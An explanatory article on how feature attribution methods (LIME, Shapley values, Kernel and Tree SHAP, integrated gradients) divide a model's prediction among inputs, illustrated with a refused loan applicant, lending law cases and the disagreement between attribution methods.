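# Feature Attribution, Sample Attribution and Counterfactual Recourse: What These Explanations Compute and Which Questions They Leave Unanswered

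## One refused loan and three ways to explain it

Feature attribution, sample attribution and counterfactual recourse are three families of techniques for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in the output. Sample attribution, also called training data attribution, scores the examples the model learned from. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different decision, and recourse is a set of actions a person can take to get a better decision. All of these techniques belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Lending is one of the field's common examples because a refusal matters to the applicant and because the law in many places requires the lender to give some explanation for it.

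### The loan model

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes a list of features, the recorded facts about a case, and returns a single number. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind attribution scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as f(x), where x is the list of features in numerical form. Their f may be a deep neural network, a collection of decision trees or anything else that turns inputs into an output. Developers usually train f rather than write it by hand. An algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit the records of past cases.

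Suppose that a lender has trained a very small model on its past borrowers. The model has three features, namely income, debt and the number of credit accounts, with money in thousands, and training has produced this rule:

score = income − debt × (2 if income is below 40, otherwise 1) + 10 if the person has 2 to 4 credit accounts

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 8 and six accounts asks for a loan. The table compares this applicant with a reference person whom the lender would approve.

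| | Applicant | Reference person |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 50 |
| Debt | 8 | 4 |
| Credit accounts | 6 | 3 |
| Score | 36 − 8 × 2 + 0 = 20 | 50 − 4 × 1 + 10 = 56 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

The rule is small, but it shares two awkward properties with real models. The effect of a debt on the score depends on the borrower's income, so no single number can describe it. The number of accounts adds 10 points only within a certain range, so a person with one account and a person with five both miss out on them.

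Anyone who has the model's formula can check an explanation against it, but this is rarely possible with a working credit model. Even a small one is hard to interpret. In *Explanation Navigator*, a study of how people misread explanations, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a three-layer neural network on only six features from a standard credit dataset and still had to treat it as opaque.

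### The score and the decision

The model returns a score of 20, and the lender then refuses the loan by applying a separate threshold of 50. If the lender lowered the threshold to 20, the applicant would get the loan with no change to the model or the application. The reference person could lose 2 thousand of income, which would lower their score by 2 points, and still be above the threshold.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. Businesses often combine a model's output with costs and benefits before they act. A lender may accept someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. A company choosing whom to send a promotion may multiply one model's estimate of the chance of a purchase by another model's estimate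 of its size, so the top-ranked customers may not be the most likely to buy. A feature can therefore change a prediction a lot without changing the decision. The paper also shows that a feature can affect the decision even when the most common attribution method gives it little weight in the prediction.

The score and the decision can even come from different companies, as in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its business partners made the decisions. The Court recognised that she could be unable to get the information from either company,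 since the lender generally does not have it and the agency could disclaim the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing the score itself counts as a decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Explaining after training

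A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, computed after training without changing the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with a directly interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, which most users can understand as it is. The loan formula would probably qualify too. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) recommends readable models when the features are meaningful and moderate in number. When there are thousands or millions of features, as in text or images, Weld and Bansal expect developers to choose models that nobody can read because they perform better. For those models, a post-hoc explanation may be the only kind available.

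A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model. Weld and Bansal compare a local explanation to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis without reciting everything she knows about medicine. In the loan model, each thousand of debt takes away two points for the applicant but only one for the reference person. Both statements are correct as local explanations, but either would be wrong as a description of the whole model. Feature attribution, sample attribution and counterfactual explanation are all local as used here, because they address why one person got one result.

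Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. If an employee of the lender told the applicant that six credit accounts were too few, the explanation would be easy to understand but false, because the bonus stops at four. If the employee said only that debt had counted against the applicant, the explanation would be true but would leave out the doubling. Weld and Bansal think that ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict in complex models. No reader could follow a complete trace of a prediction through a network with millions of nodes, and every simplification loses some accuracy.

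An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. Weld and Bansal retell the case of a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model was directly interpretable, and its plots showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Any physician would expect the opposite. The researchers concluded that asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems, so fewer of them died. The plot described the model accurately, and it was useful because it showed that the model would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had such treatment.

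### Who wants the explanation

Developers, who build and repair models, are one audience. They need plots like the asthma one, because a fault affecting a whole group of patients may not be visible in any single prediction.

Professionals who decide with a model's help need to know only whether to follow a particular recommendation about a particular person. Arya and colleagues imagine a loan officer who checks a recommended approval by looking at similar applicants who also got loans. The lack of an explanation can cause problems at this point. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which AI systems slowed down doctors in a radiology department. The systems' recommendations often conflicted with the radiologists' own judgment, and the radiologists, who could not see how the systems had reached them, often relied on their own diagnoses.

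Decision subjects are the people about whom the model decides. In the bank that Arya and colleagues describe, the decision subject is a refused applicant, Bob, who wants to know why he was unsuccessful and, above all, what he could do to change the result. (A bank executive in the same example cares little about Bob and wants to know whether the model is reasonable in general, which brings her closer to the developers.)

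Researchers have not often asked decision subjects what they want to know. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each participant had to decide whether an algorithm for predicting employment, or a health wristband for older people, should be used, and could question the researcher about it first. Participants asked which features the employment algorithm considered, how it weighed them and why its makers had included them. Several wanted to know how it would handle their own case, and one counsellor asked what options there were for correction. Participants also asked 18 times about the intention behind a system, which no calculation on the model can reveal.

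### What each technique would offer the applicant

Feature attribution would give the applicant three numbers, one each for income, debt and credit accounts, that add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 20 and the reference person's 56. Sample attribution would identify the past borrowers whose records in the training data did most to raise or lower the applicant's score. A counterfactual explanation would describe a similar applicant whom the lender would approve, and recourse would add the steps the refused applicant could take to match that profile.

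Feature attribution explains the 36-point difference between the applicant and a reference person, and does not use the approval threshold. A counterfactual explanation addresses the 30-point gap between the applicant and approval, and needs no reference person. Sample attribution concerns other people's loans rather than the applicant's own finances.

US law already requires something like parts of these explanations. Under Regulation B, a lender must give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could therefore list "number of credit accounts" as a reason without telling this applicant whether six is too many or too few.

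European law requires more. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Giving the customer the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

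From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

### A fixed answer and the questions after it

A static explanation gives the user a single fixed result after somebody else has chosen the question and the settings. In the example, the lender would decide to run feature attribution and choose the person with an income of 50 as the standard of comparison before the applicant saw any numbers. An interactive explanation, as Arya and colleagues define it, changes in response to the user's feedback, so the user can ask for more detail, or for another type of explanation, until satisfied. Arya and colleagues class the best-known feature attribution methods as static, along with counterfactual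 explanations and methods that find influential training examples, and they note that most of the literature up to 2019 focused on static explanations. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents an interactive tool, still finds that few explanation methods are interactive. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) goes further and treats the whole exchange between user and system, rather than any single output, as the unit of explanation.

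An explanation can be correct and still lack the information the user needs. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a borrower who is refused a loan and learns that annual income and loan amount were the two most important features. The borrower still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough to get the loan, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would not be enough. Xuan and colleagues note more generally that any single explanation gives only a selective view of a model.

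The applicant with the score of 20 might well go on to ask:

- If I close two of my accounts and change nothing else, will you approve me?
- Does debt count against everyone as heavily as it counted against me?
- Why did you compare me with someone who earns 50, and would the reasons look different beside someone who earns 40?
- I paid off half of that debt last month. Does the decision stand?
- My income will not rise this year. Is there anything else I can do?
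- Those past borrowers who pulled my score down: what do they have in common with me?

The lender could answer the questions about closing accounts and the repaid debt by entering new figures in the formula. The comparison with someone who earns 40 would require running feature attribution again. To say anything about the past borrowers, the lender would have to go back to the training records, which contain other people's financial histories.

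## How feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs

The 36-point gap between the applicant and the reference person can't be split cleanly among the three features, because the applicant's lower income also doubles the points lost to debt, and that extra loss comes from income and debt together. Attribution methods differ in how they divide such joint effects and in what they compare the case with. LIME and the Shapley-value methods change the inputs and record how the output changes, so they work on any model that accepts queries. Gradient methods use the model's derivatives, so they need a differentiable model and access to its internals.

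### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME represents the case as a row of ones, each standing for a component that a person can recognise, such as a word or a patch of an image. It then makes several thousand variants by switching some of the ones to zeros at random.
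2. Query the model. LIME turns each variant back into a real input, for example a text with some words missing, and records the model's output f(z).
3. Weight the variants by closeness. A variant z at distance D from the case x gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit a small linear model g. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², and may use no more than K components.

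The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a fault in the data that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

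Step 3 uses the kernel width. A small width lets only variants almost identical to the case influence the fit, while a large width gives all variants about equal weight, so the explanation describes an average over a wide region.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the version of LIME for tables of numbers. The software divides each feature into four ranges with equal shares of the training data, and a variant's component for a feature is 1 when its value falls in the same range as the case's. A variant's weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features that fall in a different range and ν is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d) for d features, whereas *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives ¾√d. The default neighbourhood is large with either width, because a variant that falls in a different range from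 the case on every feature keeps 51% of the full weight at √(0.75d) and 41% at ¾√d, however many features there are.

The loan model is a small example of the effect. We code each feature as 1 if it has the applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference person's, then fit a linear model to all eight combinations using the same weighting formula.

| Width | Weight with one feature changed | Weight with all three changed | Income | Debt | Accounts |
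|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.002 | −21.5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 1.5 (√(0.75d)) | 0.80 | 0.51 | −20.2 | −6.2 | −10 |
| Very wide | 1 | 1 | −20 | −6 | −10 |

The accounts reduce the score by 10 points in every combination, so their coefficient is the same at every width. A narrow width gives more weight to combinations that keep the applicant's debt of 8, where the lower income reduces the score by 22 points instead of 18. At a width of 0.5 the coefficients add up to −39 rather than −36, because LIME does not require their sum to equal the gap.

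With real models, the width can affect the coefficients much more. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with a model of wine quality data, one coefficient changed sign as the width changed, so the same feature could appear to raise or lower the prediction. At very small widths, the coefficients shrank to zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that the coefficients for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, changed greatly when the width changed slightly. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

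A good average fit does not show that the simple model matches the original near the case being explained. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the sampled points lay far from the case, and the simple model matched the original better at those points than at nearby ones. LIME does pass some basic checks, though. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model its coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and that features the model never uses get zero, apart from sampling noise.

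### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Add the players one at a time, credit each with the change that its arrival brings, and average those credits over every possible order. In feature attribution the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

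φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference is the effect of adding i to the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

The rule's appeal comes from its axioms, the conditions that it meets. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state them for models roughly as follows:

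- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role and have the same values get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that the model never uses gets zero.
- Linearity: if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

For a given v, no other rule satisfies the classical versions of all four properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula from a slightly different list of properties and names the resulting scores SHAP values. One of these properties, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

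Some older methods fail this test. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) compare two small decision trees for disease risk. Model A returns 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to that score for any patient with a cough. An earlier method for trees credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split, so it considers the features in only one order. Model A splits on fever first and model B splits on the cough first. As a result, for a patient with both symptoms, the method gives the cough 40 points in model A but only 25 in model B, even though the cough matters more in model B. The Shapley values for the cough are 30 in model A and 35 in model B.

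### The loan example in full

To compute Shapley values for the applicant, let v(S) be the score of a hypothetical person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference person's values for the rest. With three features, there are eight possible sets S.

| Features with the applicant's values | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 − 4 + 10 | 56 |
| Income | 36 − 4 × 2 + 10 | 38 |
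| Debt | 50 − 8 + 10 | 52 |
| Accounts | 50 − 4 + 0 | 46 |
| Income and debt | 36 − 8 × 2 + 10 | 30 |
| Income and accounts | 36 − 4 × 2 + 0 | 28 |
| Debt and accounts | 50 − 8 + 0 | 42 |
| All three | 36 − 8 × 2 + 0 | 20 |

Switching income from 50 to 36 lowers the score from 56 to 38 if debt is still at the reference value, a change of −18. If debt has already risen to 8, the same switch lowers the score from 52 to 30, a change of −22. Switching the accounts first does not affect either change. Income comes before debt in three of the six possible orders and after it in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average of −18 and −22, which is −20.

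Debt lowers the prediction by 4 points when income is still 50 and by 8 points when income has fallen to 36, so its Shapley value is the average, −6. The accounts lower the prediction by 10 points in every order. The three values, −20, −6 and −10, add up to −36.

The doubled deduction for debt accounts for the difference between −18 and −22. The extra 4 points are lost only when low income and high debt occur together, and the Shapley rule assigns 2 of them to each feature. A reader cannot tell this from the three scores. Lundberg, Erion and Lee therefore also define SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. For the applicant, these would be −18 for income alone, −4 for debt alone, −10 for accounts and −4 for income and debt together.

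Splitting a joint effect equally is a convention, although it seems to match many people's intuition. Lundberg, Erion and Lee told 34 online workers that a patient's fever and cough had together raised a risk score by 60 points, and asked them to divide the increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 points each.

### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

With d features, exact computation has to evaluate 2^d combinations of them, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10^30 for 100. Lenders' models can easily have too many features for this to be feasible.

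Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into the kind of weighted regression that LIME uses. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a combination with s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full combination, which forces the scores to add up to the whole gap. In the loan example, the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3. With ten features, a combination of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a combination of five. LIME gives high weight only to variants close to the case, while Kernel SHAP also gives it to variants close to the reference.

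Kernel SHAP reduces the number of model queries by sampling only some of the combinations and fitting the regression to those, so its scores are estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026) draws on a 2025 proof by Musco and Witter that, with a better sampling rule, the number of combinations needed for a given accuracy grows nearly in proportion to the number of features. For Kernel SHAP, the rule is to choose the size of the combination at random, then choose a combination of that size.

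Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for decision trees and sums of trees. At a split on a known feature, the case goes down one branch. At a split on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. Repeating this for every subset of known features would again take 2^d runs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee instead send all the subsets down the tree together and record the proportion that reaches each branch, separately for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. This reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2^d to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves and D the maximum depth. Tree SHAP explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

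Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, replace the count by subset size with an average over a probability. If each of the other features is known with probability p, the expected effect of income on the applicant's score is −18 − 4p. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives −20, the Shapley value. For trees, they found that eight values of p are enough to make the answer as precise as the computer's number format allows. Their version ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the earlier algorithm on ordinary processors, and they have merged it into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models.

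### The reference input

The loan calculation used one reference person, but the lender could have chosen another. The table gives the applicant's Shapley values against the original reference person and two alternatives.

| Reference person (income, debt, accounts) | Reference score | Income | Debt | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 4, 3 | 56 | −20 | −6 | −10 |
| 40, 4, 3 | 46 | −10 | −6 | −10 |
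| 50, 4, 6 | 46 | −20 | −6 | 0 |

Income and accounts look equally important when the applicant is compared with someone who earns 40. If the comparison is instead with someone who also has six accounts, the accounts receive an attribution of zero, although the applicant still misses the 10-point bonus. Both alternatives score 46, so the size of the gap does not determine how it is divided. Both also fall below the lender's threshold of 50, so these attributions compare one refused person with another.

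According to Sarpong and Commey, common baselines include a vector of zeros, the population average and a sample of training cases. With a sample, the method in effect computes Shapley values against each case and averages them. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary person, but the lender still has to choose whom to sample. Sampling from all past applicants would give different results from sampling only approved applicants.

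### What replaces a missing feature

When features depend on one another, there are two main ways of filling in the unknown ones. The interventional treatment keeps the applicant's known values and takes the rest from reference cases, ignoring any connection between them. The conditional treatment averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values. In symbols, where x is the applicant, x′ a reference case and X a random person from the data:

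- Interventional: v(S) = average of f(x's values for S, x′'s values for the rest)
- Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people whose values for S equal x's

Suppose the lender's records include postcodes, which the loan formula does not use, and people in the applicant's postcode tend to have low incomes. The interventional treatment gives the postcode zero, since changing it never changes the score. But knowing the postcode lowers the expected score, so the conditional treatment attributes part of the applicant's low score to it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in a linear model of mortality trained on US health survey data. The model did not use body mass index, but the feature still had nonzero conditional Shapley values because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

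Chen and colleagues argue that the right treatment depends on the purpose. For a refused borrower they recommend the interventional treatment, because the borrower wants to know about the bank's model. They tested this on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with those that had the highest scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test was almost certain to favour that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction would fall if that feature were set to its average.

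A second test used expression data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes. A researcher in this setting wants to understand the biology rather than one model, which may use only one gene from a correlated group.

Each treatment has a practical drawback. The interventional treatment can produce combinations that no real person has, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. The conditional treatment requires a further model of how the features relate, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Looking up matching people in the training data instead does not work well. If the applicant's exact income, debt and number of accounts are each unique in the data, learning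 any one identifies the applicant, and all three features get the same score regardless of the formula, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to get better estimates from large models pre-trained on tables of data.

Methods called "SHAP" do not all treat absent features the same way. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional expectations, but they then assume that the features are independent to make the calculation practical, which makes it an interventional calculation. The most widely used form of Tree SHAP uses the training counts stored in the branches. Wettenstein and colleagues note that this form can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function.

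### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input moves slightly. In the loan model, the applicant's gradients are 1 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for accounts, because a tiny change in income or accounts crosses no boundary. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's difference from the reference person gives −14, −8 and 0. The total is −22, which leaves out any effect of the accounts.

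Neural networks have the same problem wherever their output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

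IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (2, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 3α along the line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1.5. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the reference to the input in x₁, gives a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which integrates to 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6, the full output. Multiplying the gradients at (2, 3) by the inputs would have given each input a score of 6, or 12 in total.

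A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output. In the example, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives each input a score of 3.15 with 20 equal steps and 3.01 with 300.

Integrated gradients is guaranteed to account for the full total only when the function is continuous. The loan score jumps when income drops below 40 and when the number of accounts passes four. Gradients do not capture these jumps, so integrated gradients would account for only about 19 of the applicant's 36 points. The method is equally unsuitable for tree models, whose outputs change only in jumps.

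Attributions along other routes from the reference to the input also add up to the 6-point change in output. If x₁ moves from 0 to 2 first, the output does not change until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all 6 points. Reversing the order gives all 6 to x₁. The Shapley rule averages the attributions from these two routes, giving each variable 3 points, the same as integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same prediction differently. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1, 3) with a zero reference. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the reference to the point. The Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. They argue for the straight line because no other single path always treats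 interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements under different sets of axioms.

### Images

An image classifier takes thousands of pixels as input, and its attributions are usually heatmaps. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Such maps tend to be noisy. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two common remedies from earlier work. SmoothGrad averages the maps over many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM pools gradients inside the network to produce a coarser map that more often covers whole objects.

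The usual reference for integrated gradients is a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used one to examine a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary. With a black reference, the formula gives a black pixel a score of zero because the pixel does not differ from the reference, even if its darkness is what identifies the object.

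LIME divides an image into patches of similar colour and greys some of them out, instead of changing individual pixels. This takes many queries to the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one image took about 10 minutes for a large network. Using patches also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of patches will reveal this, since the tone covers the whole image.

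### The tokens of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce their output one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can score the preceding tokens for that step. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts attribution methods for prompts into perturbation, surrogate, gradient and decomposition methods. It uses AttnLRP, a decomposition method that passes a relevance score backwards through the network's layers to the prompt.

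Gradients are attractive for large models because they take little computation. A model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *ABLE* (2026) multiplies the embedding of each question token by the gradient of an answer option's log-probability and adds up the products to get a single score. This takes one forward and one backward pass per sample. *ABLE* uses the scores to compare language models.

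Multiplying by the input implicitly compares each token with a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how the probability of the response changes when one prompt token is unknown. The token's position remains in the prompt, and any token in the vocabulary could fill it. This applies the conditional treatment of a missing feature to text.

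An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Liu and colleagues offer three versions of a gradient method, which trace the score of one next word, the whole distribution over possible next words, or the model's confidence. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 described a person as "liberal" or "conservative", and the method traced these words to "Columbia" and "the South" respectively. For translation, where many next words could be right, they recommend the version for the whole distribution. On tests that remove tokens and measure the effect, the distribution and confidence versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their scores measure the strength of an influence and are never negative, so they do not show whether a token made a word more or less likely. Unlike Shapley values, they also do not add up to a difference in output.

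Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most existing methods are better suited to models that process a whole text at once than to models that generate text token by token. Their method adds second derivatives, which capture how the gradient changes, and a measure of the information lost when a token is hidden. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts using token scores from smaller models, so the scores describe those models rather than the one that receives the shortened prompt.

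Longer answers are also harder to attribute, because a language model generates each token from both the prompt and its own earlier output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that the usual approach adds up scores for the prompt's direct influence on each output token, and so omits influence that passes through earlier output.

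Suppose a language model reads the applicant's figures and the lender's threshold, then writes "20" and then "refused". The "20" depends 90% on the figures and 10% on the threshold. "Refused" depends 80% on the "20", 5% directly on the figures and 15% directly on the threshold. An explanation of "refused" that counts only direct influence makes the threshold look three times as important as the figures. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, also counts influence that passes through "20", which gives the figures 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and the threshold 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23.

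In tests on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, CAGE improved measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average. CAGE sets negative influences to zero so that the shares are never negative and add up to 1. A phrase in the prompt that made "refused" less likely would therefore get no score for doing so.

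## Why attribution scores conflict and what they cannot establish

Two attribution methods can give the refused applicant different reasons. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's difference from the reference person gives −14 for income, −8 for debt and 0 for credit accounts, while the Shapley values are −20, −6 and −10. Both methods rank income first, but a lender that had to name a second reason would choose debt using gradients and the number of credit accounts using Shapley values.

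The last column of the table shows how much the applicant's score of 20 would rise if one feature took the reference person's value and the other two stayed the same.

| | Gradient × difference | Shapley value | Rise in score from changing this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (36 to 50) | −14 | −20 | 22 |
| Debt (8 to 4) | −8 | −6 | 8 |
| Accounts (6 to 3) | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The gradients are exact for small changes to the applicant's features but inaccurate for larger ones. An income of 50 adds 22 points, not the 14 estimated from the gradient, because it also ends the doubled deduction for debt.

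The Shapley values correctly divide the whole 36-point gap, but they are averages, and no single change to the application is worth 20 points.

Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts between attribution scores to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity a method passes back through a network. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

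### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

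The researchers based six measures on these habits. The table shows the results for the applicant's two explanations, with the first four measures calculated using the top two features.

| Measure | What it counts | Gradient vs Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1/2 |
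| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photographs. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, so sampling noise was not the main cause of the conflicts. For one model, a neural network that predicted the risk category of US criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants.

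The pattern of agreement fits what the methods compute. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by a distance from a reference. Pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed strongly on tabular data.

The methods disagreed more with 20 features than with seven, and more still on text, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored image segments or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

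In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because a fault may contradict what experts expect, as the pneumonia model's treatment of asthma did for physicians.

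The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem at work. Half of them had personal rules such as picking a favourite algorithm, 36% described no method, and the other 14% proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

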